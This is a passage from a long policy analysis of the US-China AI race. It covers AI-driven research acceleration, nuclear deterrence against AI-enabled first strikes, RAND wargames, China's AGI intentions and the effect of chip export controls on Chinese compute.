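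The hardest quantity to measure is *b*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI saved engineers any time. In a survey this spring, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. At 15% a point, they would have become more than nine times as productive.

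Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains, and people are only one input to research. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If people supply a third of the research effort and compute supplies the rest, quadrupling people's productivity multiplies total effort by only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, which works out to 3% per point. A 1.6-fold gain would also explain how Anthropic's engineers can report a fourfold gain while the company finds no sustained doubling of its pace of research.

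But the 15% threshold is uncertain too. Another estimate in the paper is that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. If research effort still only tripled, *a* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to roughly 7%, below the engineers' own estimate. Two of the paper's authors, writing for the research organisation METR (2026), call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also expect *b* to keep rising as models get better at research.

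### What the laboratories report

AI companies say their models already speed up research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from writing code to supervising agents that can write entire files. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of its researchers, the models released in 2025 did better half the time and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time.

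OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. An OpenAI chart reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026) shows the median researcher using about $600 worth of these agents a day in late August, up from almost nothing in February. At that rate, use over 250 working days would come to $150,000.

These figures show that researchers rely heavily on AI, but more spending and more code do not necessarily produce a better model. The early gains may also be the easiest. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares a research agent to a robot that helps pick apples and starts with the low-hanging ones. If training a model involved two processes that each used half the compute, an AI that eliminated almost all the compute needed for one would nearly double overall efficiency. Progress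 would then stall until somebody improved the other.

Testing ideas also takes chips. By one estimate, 90% of the compute that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If AI produces ideas faster than developers can test them, the country with the most chips, currently the United States, will gain most from automated research.

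The benefits may also spread to followers. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which the whole field can start to accelerate when organisations share improvements, even if no single developer could do so alone. A country that kept its research secret to protect its lead might therefore slow itself down. The model also implies that AI self-improvement can become self-amplifying before progress visibly speeds up, so a government could miss the start of an intelligence explosion in its own laboratories or a rival's.

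Faster AI progress would not necessarily lengthen the leading state's lead in months, but it would mean more progress in each of those months. Whether the leader can dominate other states then depends on what it can do with its better AI before the follower has it too.

### From better AI to better weapons

In the 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half the experts gave at least even odds that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. At that pace, a lead of two or three years in AI could become the kind of advantage in weapons that Aschenbrenner saw in the Gulf War, provided armies can get new weapons as quickly as AI can design them.

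In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that the first state to build AGI would gain lasting dominance. Even if an AGI produced a brilliant design for drone swarms, he argues, somebody would still have to build the factories, and officers would have to make thousands of decisions about how to use the drones, often against the wishes of other parts of the organisation. He expects the greatest military advantage to go to whichever country best reorganises its defence industry, which probably depends more on its government than on its AI.

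Slow production does not by itself shorten a lead, because the rival has to build factories too. If both countries need three years to field a new weapon and the rival starts a year later, the leader still has the weapon to itself for a year. But slow production also gives the rival time to notice the factories and prepare a countermeasure, which may be much cheaper than the weapon. If robots could build the weapons in months, as Aschenbrenner expects, the rival would have far less warning.

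A short lead could matter more in cyberwarfare, because cyberattacks need no new factories. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI progress to accelerate first on tasks whose results are easy to check, such as software. Fearon accepts that a state could gain a large advantage in conventional war, at least briefly, if its AI could disable an enemy's command systems and remove every intruder from its own. He does not know whether that is realistic. If both sides could break into each other's systems, neither could be sure its own would work, which might make both more reluctant to attack.

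Fearon guesses that AI would help defenders on land, because attackers have to cross open ground under increasingly accurate fire. He is more worried about Taiwan, where better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an invasion. An early lead could therefore decide an important war without giving the winner control over every rival.

### Could a rival catch up?

RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) contrasts two views of what happens after one country gets AGI. Rivals might invest and imitate until the lead disappeared, as they have with earlier technologies, or AGI might let the leader entrench its position permanently. The leader could do this through the feedback loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, in which better models earn more money, which pays for more chips and data, which improve the models further. So far, though, AI companies have funded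 their growth mostly with investors' money. A rival government could match that funding but still be unable to get chips if nobody would sell them to it.

Chinese models trail American ones by months, and theft could shorten the gap further. Copying the leader's methods helps less if the follower has few chips. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for the main stage of training by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale. A developer limited to a quarter of the leader's compute could match the leader's present model in 18 months at the faster rate, or in nearly three and a half years at the slower one. Large Chinese projects probably fall between these cases.

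A lead therefore seems unlikely to last on its own unless AI research accelerated strongly and the leader kept its secrets. But the leader could use a temporary advantage to stop others from ever catching up, for example by threatening to destroy their data centres. Most countries have no nuclear weapons and might have to give in, but if the United States were the leader, China and Russia could threaten to destroy American cities in return.

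### Would nuclear weapons still deter?

Fearon argues that the decisive feature of nuclear weapons is that they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, which makes economic size much less important. The United States has a vastly larger economy than North Korea and thousands more warheads, yet it cannot safely invade North Korea and has failed to make it give up its nuclear programme. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The country with better AI might win a dispute over something its rival cared little about, but a government fighting for survival would accept a very high risk.

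To escape this, the leader would have to destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons before they could be used, or intercept nearly all of those the rival launched. Aschenbrenner and other writers think superintelligence might be able to do both. Fearon's replies are as follows:

| What AI might do | What the rival could do about it |
|---|---|
| Track submarines at sea | Use decoys, or keep submarines in large lakes such as Baikal |
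| Find mobile launchers and bombers | Add decoys, keep bombers in the air, hide spare weapons underground |
| Intercept almost every missile | Build missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle bombs in by land and sea |
| Break into nuclear command systems | Disconnect them from outside networks and use random codes printed on paper |

Some of this is already happening. Russia seems to have developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worried about American missile defence. Fearon also cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that no computer may be able to combine data from enough sensors to pick out every real weapon among the decoys.

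Critics can answer that people are bad at predicting what something much cleverer than themselves could do. Rendall and colleagues cite the suggestion that humans asking whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. They add that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely. Fearon replies that if AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow, no policy would protect against it. He adds that racing to build it would then make little sense, since people could not trust even their own government with such power. He would rather look for things AGI could not do, such as predict which way a general will attack if the general tosses a coin to decide.

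Fearon's case is stronger if AI improves slowly than if it improves suddenly. Decoys and new submarines take years to build, so delays slow the defender as well as the attacker. He accepts that AGI could make a first strike against today's forces more likely to succeed. The remedies are also dangerous, especially bombs hidden in foreign cities and missiles that nobody can recall after launch. He admits he has no remedy if AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons.

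### Why a disarming strike must be almost perfect

Suppose a country has 100 launchers in different places, each with one missile, and an attacker has the same chance *p* of destroying each launcher. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is *p*¹⁰⁰. The last column adds a missile defence that stops 90% of the missiles fired by the surviving launchers.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance that no launcher survives | Chance that no missile gets through the defence |
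|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 37% |
| 99% | 37% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 99% |

An attacker that could destroy each launcher with 99% certainty would still face a 63% chance of retaliation. Adding missile defence would cut that to about 10%, so people who fear a disarming strike are right that two imperfect systems can together achieve what neither could alone. But a 10% chance of losing a city is still a very large risk to take deliberately. Submarines increase the risk because each carries many missiles. If one submarine with 12 missiles survived, the same defence would have only a 28% chance of stopping them all.

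The calculation assumes that each launcher survives or is destroyed independently of the others. A cyberattack on the command system could stop them all from firing, so it is a more serious threat than better tracking of individual submarines. Fearon answers that the rival would eventually restore its communications, so the attacker would have to follow up quickly with missiles or overthrow the government. A single mistake could also spare many launchers. If the attacker's AI misread one type of decoy, dozens might survive. Nobody can rehearse such a strike against the real forces, so even a leader whose AI predicted 99.9% success would have no good way to check the figure.

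### What people do when they believe in dominance

RAND has tested how people might act on such uncertain judgements in its "Day After AGI" exercises. Players take the roles of senior officials on the US National Security Council and have to agree on advice for the president. Rich Girven of RAND describes 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders taking part. The runs took more than 1,400 player-hours in total, or about 13 players per run.

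*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The players first learned from American intelligence that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had passed a threshold it regarded as AGI, and asked the government for direct support. The players had to decide whether to believe each claim, and they had little means of checking.

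Players who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage recommended more aggressive action, which would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures. They also gave more serious consideration to options that might help American AI but destabilise relations with China. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hold China back or speed up American work, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

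RAND did not assign these beliefs at random, so players who already favoured a hard line may have been more likely to believe in a first-mover advantage. The crisis was also simulated. Still, all the players faced the same crisis, and they disagreed about how to respond largely because they disagreed about what AGI would bring. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether a first-mover advantage would last. It would have to do so while the evidence on acceleration and nuclear vulnerability was still as uncertain as it is now.

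Beliefs about dominance can therefore drive policy whether or not they are true. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders expect AI to do. Frelinger and Mueller list the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting advantage among the causes of an all-out race. Fearon thinks a planned nuclear first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. A Chinese leader unconvinced by his argument might put nuclear forces on higher alert, and American leaders could interpret that as preparation for an attack.

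## Is China racing to AGI?

American arguments for racing usually assume that China is racing too. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* includes a clip of Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". If China isn't trying to reach AGI first, an American crash programme would have no rival to beat and might prompt China to start racing.

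People in China use the term "AGI" loosely, according to Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, which gives the example of an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai. Qian suggests that anyone who wants to know how seriously China takes AGI should first decide what they mean by AGI and whom they mean by China. The country's leaders, the banks and ministries that provide funding, and the companies that train models do not all want the same thing.

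### What the government says about AGI

The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI", a much more ordinary idea. The Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, first used the term at a meeting in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, when it stressed the development of 通用人工智能. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, an early 2025 debate between an invented Believer and Skeptic, gives both interpretations. The Believer argues that everyone was talking about human-level AI at the time, so the leaders must have had it in mind. The Skeptic points to an article published a couple of months later in People's Daily, the party's newspaper. It referred to the meeting and contrasted general-purpose AI with specialised AI, but didn't suggest that general-purpose AI would outthink people. The Skeptic has the better evidence, because party media often clarify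 major announcements this way.

Xi Jinping called AI a strategic technology at a Politburo study session in April 2025 but did not mention AGI, according to a newsletter copied on the site Personal Learnings. China's main national AI policy, "AI Plus", doesn't mention AGI either. It aims to get AI into factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, and its targets measure adoption. The State Council, China's cabinet, wants AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China could meet those targets without building a more capable model than its rivals.

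The current five-year plan, which the legislature passed in March 2026, mentions AGI in half a sentence. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a forum post that includes the Chinese text, translates the passage as "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The verb "explore" commits the government to very little, and the sentence sets no date or budget.

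The EU-funded translation of the *15th Five-Year Plan* lists AI as one of eight frontier fields, along with fusion, deep-sea exploration and space. The AI entry includes plans for better chips and software, and for research on how models reach their decisions. A plan to build a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" appears under brain science instead, next to new treatments for brain diseases.

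Some of the plan's language is much stronger. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that China will use "extraordinary measures" to become a leader in AI and other technologies. In the translation, the passage on "unconventional measures" covers chips, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing, but does not name AI, though AI needs several of these. This looks more like a plan to stop depending on foreign suppliers than a plan to reach AGI first. German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* finds that the plan treats AI as a general-purpose technology and gives priority to using it widely. Janes reports that the plan also calls for the army to move towards "intelligentised" warfare, but an army can buy drones and targeting software without AGI.

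### China's stated position

China presents AI as something all countries should share. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 calls AI "an international public good that benefits mankind" (full text in Xinhua, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Premier Li Qiang launched the plan in Shanghai three days after the United States published its own plan to win the race. He warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and cited a shortage of chips as one obstacle.

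The Chinese government objects to American chip controls on the grounds that the United States is breaking up supply chains to preserve its technological hegemony, according to PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026). On this view, the controls harm poorer countries as well as China because they leave a few American companies in charge of a technology everyone needs. China's own export controls on critical minerals weaken its case for open supply chains, although Beijing describes them as a response to American pressure.

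At the same conference Li proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed its founding agreement for China on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that 29 countries became founding members and eight more joined soon afterwards, most of them from Asia, Africa and Latin America. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* names Russia, Brazil and Serbia among the founders.

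The next day, Xi spoke at the conference in person for the first time and called for international cooperation on AI. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) describes the speech as a challenge to American dominance of the field. In 2026 Xi has also called for AI to remain under human control. The Skeptic can take such calls as a sign of caution. But ChinaTalk's Believer notes that only someone who expects very powerful AI has reason to worry about losing control of it, so these calls may also show that Chinese leaders are beginning to take AGI seriously.

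China is plainly competing to get other countries to adopt its models, standards and institutions. Jensen Huang and David Sacks also measure winning by whose technology the world uses. But China's official documents give little sign that the government has entered the race to superintelligence that Aschenbrenner describes.

### Where the money goes

Stanford HAI's figures for private AI investment in 2024 use the same definition for China and the United States. This makes them a fairer basis for comparing the two countries than spending on a Chinese state programme and an American company's data centres, which are often compared. The other figures here come from ChinaTalk.

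| Type of spending | China | United States | American figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2024 | $9.3 billion | $109.1 billion | 12 |
| One cloud company's capital spending per year | Alibaba, $17.5 billion (planned from 2025) | Microsoft, $75.6 billion (2024) | 4 |
| A large company's investment in an AI developer | Alibaba in Moonshot, $1 billion | Microsoft in OpenAI, $14 billion | 14 |

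The gap in private investment between the US and China has probably widened, since the American total approached $300 billion in 2025, according to Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War*. But private investment figures exclude state funds and company spending from profits, both of which matter a great deal in China. DeepSeek, for example, had taken no outside money by early 2025 because its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, fully funded it.

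The largest state commitment in ChinaTalk's debate is the Bank of China's January 2025 promise of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years. The bank's chairman called large AI models "a strategic pillar for ensuring national security", and the head of Zhipu, a developer that openly aims at AGI, co-chaired the launch. The Believer takes this as proof of commitment. The Skeptic replies that the money is spread over the whole AI industry and will also go to robots, new materials and low-flying aircraft. State banks also tend to avoid the risky bets that AGI research requires.

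Even if all of it went to AI computing, it would come to $28 billion a year. Adding Alibaba's planned spending would bring the total to $45.5 billion, less than the $52.6 billion that Google alone spent on capital in 2024.

The projects that the government funds under the term AGI are more telling. After the Politburo meeting, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology made AGI (通用人工智能) a focus of a funding round, together with humanoid robots and the metaverse. The target for the AGI projects was data centres with 1,024 graphics chips by 2025. Even if all of these were H100s, that would be about 3% of the number needed for the 10²⁶-operation training run in the first section. Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong have their own AGI programmes, which pool computing power and data for research on large models, but the detailed plans concentrate on uses such as healthcare and city management.

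The United States has no state AGI project either. The Genesis Mission directs laboratories towards scientific problems, and American companies pay for most of the large training runs. So the lack of a Chinese state project does not by itself show that only the United States is racing. Chinese companies' much lower spending is stronger evidence for that claim.

### What Chinese companies want

Several Chinese developers openly want AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, says, "Our destination is AGI." Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, has called it "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, says his company researches superintelligence and how to align it. In January 2026, leading figures from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent spoke at AGI-Next, a summit held by Zhipu and Tsinghua University, as ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation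 of 2026* (2026) recounts.

Alibaba has much more money than the start-ups. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, defines AGI as AI that can perform more than 80% of human capabilities. He reasons that wages make up half of the world's economic output, so AGI would create the world's largest industry. In September 2025 he went further and described AGI as a step towards superintelligence. Wu's argument is about profit, and an American chief executive could make the same one. It does not depend on China reaching AGI before the United States, or on the army using it.

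Others are doubtful. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, says that nobody yet knows how to reach AGI, and 01.AI, a start-up founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, has largely given up building its own foundation models. Zhu Songchun, who heads a Beijing institute devoted to AGI, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think that AGI must be able to act in the physical world. If they are right, a bigger language model would not produce AGI, and China's strength in robotics would matter more.

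DeepSeek's success in early 2025 changed some minds. Allen Zhu, a prominent investor who had called AGI's advocates "delusional", said that DeepSeek was almost making him believe in it. Within weeks, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met both Premier Li Qiang and President Xi Jinping. But in his government report that spring, Li promised wider use of large models, along with AI-enabled phones and computers, and executives from hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD got the best seats at the meeting with Xi.

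The government also made Baidu wait months for a licence to offer its chatbot, ERNIE, to the public, although the company had a demonstration version in March 2023. It would probably not have held up one of its leading developers if it believed that a lead of a few months could be decisive.

### Who built the story of a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues that Americans largely invented the race. He writes in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), that the story of a race "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". A race needs two competitors trying to win, and he finds the stronger versions of the story almost only in the West. He thinks the real race to AGI is among companies, most of them American.

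He and three co-authors tested part of this claim in *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026) by tracing who promoted the story and what they wanted from it. One co-author describes the findings in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The article covers testimony, advertisements, lobbying papers and political appointments starting in 2017, when China announced its aim to lead the world in AI by 2030.

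In 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that privacy rules on facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Scale AI warned Congress about Chinese military spending on AI and won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. Opponents of a California safety bill argued in 2024 that it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission on Trump's AI Action Plan and cited it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules.

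US officials have used the idea of a race with China to justify opposite policies. The Biden administration used it to justify restricting chips, because many of its officials thought that the first country to reach AGI might gain lasting dominance. Sriram Krishnan, an adviser to Trump, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and his colleagues cited competition with China as a reason to spread American technology as widely as possible.

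This method is good at showing who promoted the story and how they stood to gain, but it cannot show how far the story changed any official's mind. A claim may also be true even if the people making it profit from it, and some of the story's promoters believed it. Transformer has an interest of its own, which it discloses. Its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded research groups that helped shape the Biden-era chip controls.

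Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion therefore depends on the Chinese evidence as well. Rendall and colleagues accept it with some caution. They find that China is not obviously talking or behaving, "at any rate in public", as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They also do not see the secrecy or technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race.

### Reasons to suspect a race anyway

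Some Chinese experts describe AI as a contest between great powers. Gao Wen, who runs a large state laboratory and once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in People's Daily in February 2025 that AI was moving from "weak" to "strong" and was a commanding height in such a contest. In a 2025 speech summarised by Geopolitechs (2025), Li Qiang said that Xi thinks AI is on the verge of explosive growth. Xi also likes to invoke "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that gave Mao's China nuclear weapons and a space launcher, but ChinaTalk found in 2025 that he had used the phrase only in general terms and had not applied it to AGI.

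China has also become more secretive. In 2022 it stopped submitting machines to the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers, and it restricts the travel of some AI researchers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* suggests that the machines are missing from the ranking because announcements of Chinese supercomputers had often led to American sanctions. Owners of smuggled chips had even more reason to keep quiet. The study's data covered only 10 to 20% of China's estimated AI computing performance. That share did not fall as secrecy increased, but the data could have missed a large project.

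The two sides of ChinaTalk's debate disagree most sharply about why China had no clusters of 100,000 chips in early 2025. The Believer blames American export controls. The Skeptic answers that China added an estimated one million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but scattered them over many small sites and left many idle. In the Skeptic's view, nobody with money believed in AGI strongly enough to put the chips in one place. The two sides could both be partly right, because a buyer unsure of future chip supplies has less reason to plan a giant site.

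ChinaTalk concludes that the Skeptic has the stronger case, especially on government policy. Newer evidence changes this only slightly. The five-year plan now mentions AGI, and Alibaba talks about superintelligence, but there is still no public sign that Beijing has put its best researchers and chips into one project.

### How the story could make itself true

A false belief that China is racing could start a real race. American officials who believe it restrict chip exports and promise to dominate AI. Chinese leaders conclude that the United States wants to hold China back, so they fund domestic chips and hide their computers. Americans then cite the spending and secrecy as proof that China was racing all along. Part of this has already happened with supercomputers.

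Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which a cornered China looks for ways to pressure the United States, possibly around Taiwan. In the trust dilemma discussed earlier, each state holds back only if it is confident enough that the other will, and talk of winning at all costs reduces that confidence.

The story of a race also weakens the people who argue for restraint. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at one meeting said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. In Washington, Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for cooperation on AI rules, and conservatives accused him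 of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials.

But Chinese leaders also react to how much American companies spend and what the resulting models can do. In July 2026 DigiChina's *Forum* noted that the two governments were already exchanging cybersecurity measures aimed at each other's frontier models. If an American model could break into Chinese networks, Beijing would have a reason to want an equal one even if nobody in Washington had mentioned a race. Ending talk of a race would remove only one of its causes.

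### What would show that the state was racing

Public documents can't settle whether China is racing to AGI, because a government with a secret AGI programme might publish the same bland plans as one without. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that China has such a programme at 30%. If a government with a secret programme would publish plans like these half the time, and a government without one always would, reading them should lower the estimate only to about 18%.

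How China uses its chips is better evidence, because scattering them would slow down a secret project. ChinaTalk would take it as a sign of change if the government or major investors began radically centralising resources and changed their public tone. Transformer also considers centralised computing power necessary for a serious state effort. China's five-year plan promises a national computing network, with a platform to monitor and schedule capacity. That would help many customers share many data centres, but training a single frontier model works best with the chips close together.

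A clearer sign that China is racing to AGI would be the government ordering Alibaba or Tencent to hand over chips to a chosen developer, or companies that had always released their model weights suddenly stopping. Large new data centers that served no customers would also be hard to explain commercially. More subsidies for chip factories would be much weaker evidence, because China wanted its own chip industry long before anyone in Beijing spoke of AGI.

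## Have the chip controls slowed China?

The United States designed its chip controls to slow China down. Any estimate of their effect has to compare China's actual progress with a guess at what it would have been without them. Other things have also held China back. Beijing discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 and restricted purchases of the H200, and Chinese developers have much less money than their American rivals. It is also hard to compare China before and after the controls, because until April 2025 Nvidia could nearly always sell it some version of its chips.

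Jensen Huang's claim that China's AI market is worth $50 billion a year allows a rough estimate of what China could buy without the controls. Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, costs roughly $40,000, according to Epoch AI, so $50 billion would buy 1.25 million of them. Each has about 2.3 times the H100's rated speed, which makes the total 2.9 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute China has. That is probably too high, since the $50 billion would also have to cover servers and networking. Still, without the controls, China could plausibly have doubled its compute in a year or so.

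### What Chinese factories can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia will make 5.9 million much faster chips in 2026. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's 2026 output comes to 880,000 and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei will produce just under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. At the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, the figure is at most 6%.

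Epoch AI based its estimate on how much memory Huawei could obtain from each source and how many chips that memory would support. The last column below converts the chips at their rated speeds.

| Memory in Huawei's 2026 chips | Chips | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Slower, ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory from before 2026 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
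| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Foreign memory supports about two-fifths of Huawei's computing power this year. Much of it dates from the last months of 2024, when Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks before the American restriction on memory took effect. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. If it does, the restriction will first have its full effect in 2027, and Huawei's growth so far is weak evidence of how well the restriction works.

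Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output, if Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. This projection excludes chips with ordinary memory, which provide the largest share of Huawei's computing power this year. Huawei's published plans include no more of these chips after the current generation, but it could change its plans if high-bandwidth memory stayed scarce. Epoch AI's optimistic estimate for 2030 is 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, still less than a fifth of what it expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

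The Chinese memory may also arrive late. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* relays a Korean report that CXMT was still testing the type of memory Huawei needs and was unlikely to mass-produce it within the year. Without the 240,000 chips that depend on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output would fall from 3.8% of Nvidia's to about 3.3%.

SMIC should be able to make far more processors than Huawei can fit with memory. The research firm SemiAnalysis conservatively puts its capacity for advanced chips at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. But SMIC is slower than TSMC and wastes more of what it makes. JP Morgan estimates, reported by Tom's Hardware, that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from raw wafer to finished package, compared with about three for similar chips at TSMC. SMIC also cannot fit many more transistors into the same area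 without better lithography machines. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

Epoch AI attributes much of Huawei's disadvantage to the controls, which restrict both its access to memory and its factories' access to chipmaking machines. The controls cannot explain all of it, because Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, was already years behind TSMC when they began.

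### Chips from abroad

Most of China's compute comes from chips made abroad. ChinaTalk added up every source of compute it could find, using company filings for legal sales and simulations for unreported chips.

| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents, median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chip designers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
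| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Renting abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

If the median estimates are right, smuggled and rented chips provide about 52% of the compute available to Chinese companies, roughly doubling what they would otherwise have.

Legal sales are the best-documented item, and H20s made up nearly half of the computing power sold. The H200 has added little. An official statement in July 2026 called exports of it "minimal", although Washington had allowed them since January. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* cites a reported limit of 75,000 H200s per customer and points out that Chinese customers faced no such cap when they rented chips, including the Blackwells they could not buy. The November 2026 rule has since introduced a cap on rentals.

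Smuggling is much harder to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two estimates of the total through 2025. The first starts from court cases and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or missing, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases to reach a median of 530,000. The second estimates the size of the resale market in China and has a median of 700,000. The combined median is 660,000. The top of the combined range is more than five times the bottom, mainly because investigators might have found anything from a tenth to four-fifths of the trade.

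CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk's estimate builds on this one, and Epoch AI adapted part of the same method, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than if they were independent. ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of a single prosecution. Even so, Epoch AI thinks smuggling is unlikely to supply the millions of chips China would need to close most of the gap with American cloud companies.

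Estimates of rented compute differ even more. Singh reports that the Institute for Progress thinks the rented share of China's AI compute could grow from a quarter at the end of 2026 to a third a year later. ChinaTalk's table already implies more than a third, although its later study found only about a fifth. Only the cloud companies know how much they rent to Chinese customers, and ChinaTalk got no figures when it asked the four largest American ones.

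ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in communicating with distant data centres. This seems a weak obstacle, because the chips in a training run have to communicate quickly with one another, but the developer only has to send in the data and collect the results. A reader of the article suggested that legal limits on moving Chinese users' data abroad matter more.

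The same reader linked to a Chinese official's claim that the country had 1.59 million petaflops of AI compute at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). If the official meant 16-bit operations, that equals 1.6 million H100s. ChinaTalk's figures for chips inside China add up to about 1.8 million, so the two roughly agree.

### How far behind Chinese models are

If chips were all that mattered, Chinese models should be far behind. Epoch AI, the US government's testing centre CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute have each measured the gap by the age of the American models that Chinese models match. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) covers the British study, which compares open-weight models with the best closed ones.

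| Who measured | What they compared | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best models since 2023, on many tests | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI (2026) | DeepSeek V4 Pro, in five fields | About 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |

CAISI uses a method from school testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, give or take 28 points, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On CAISI's scale, that gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are roughly 13 times DeepSeek's.

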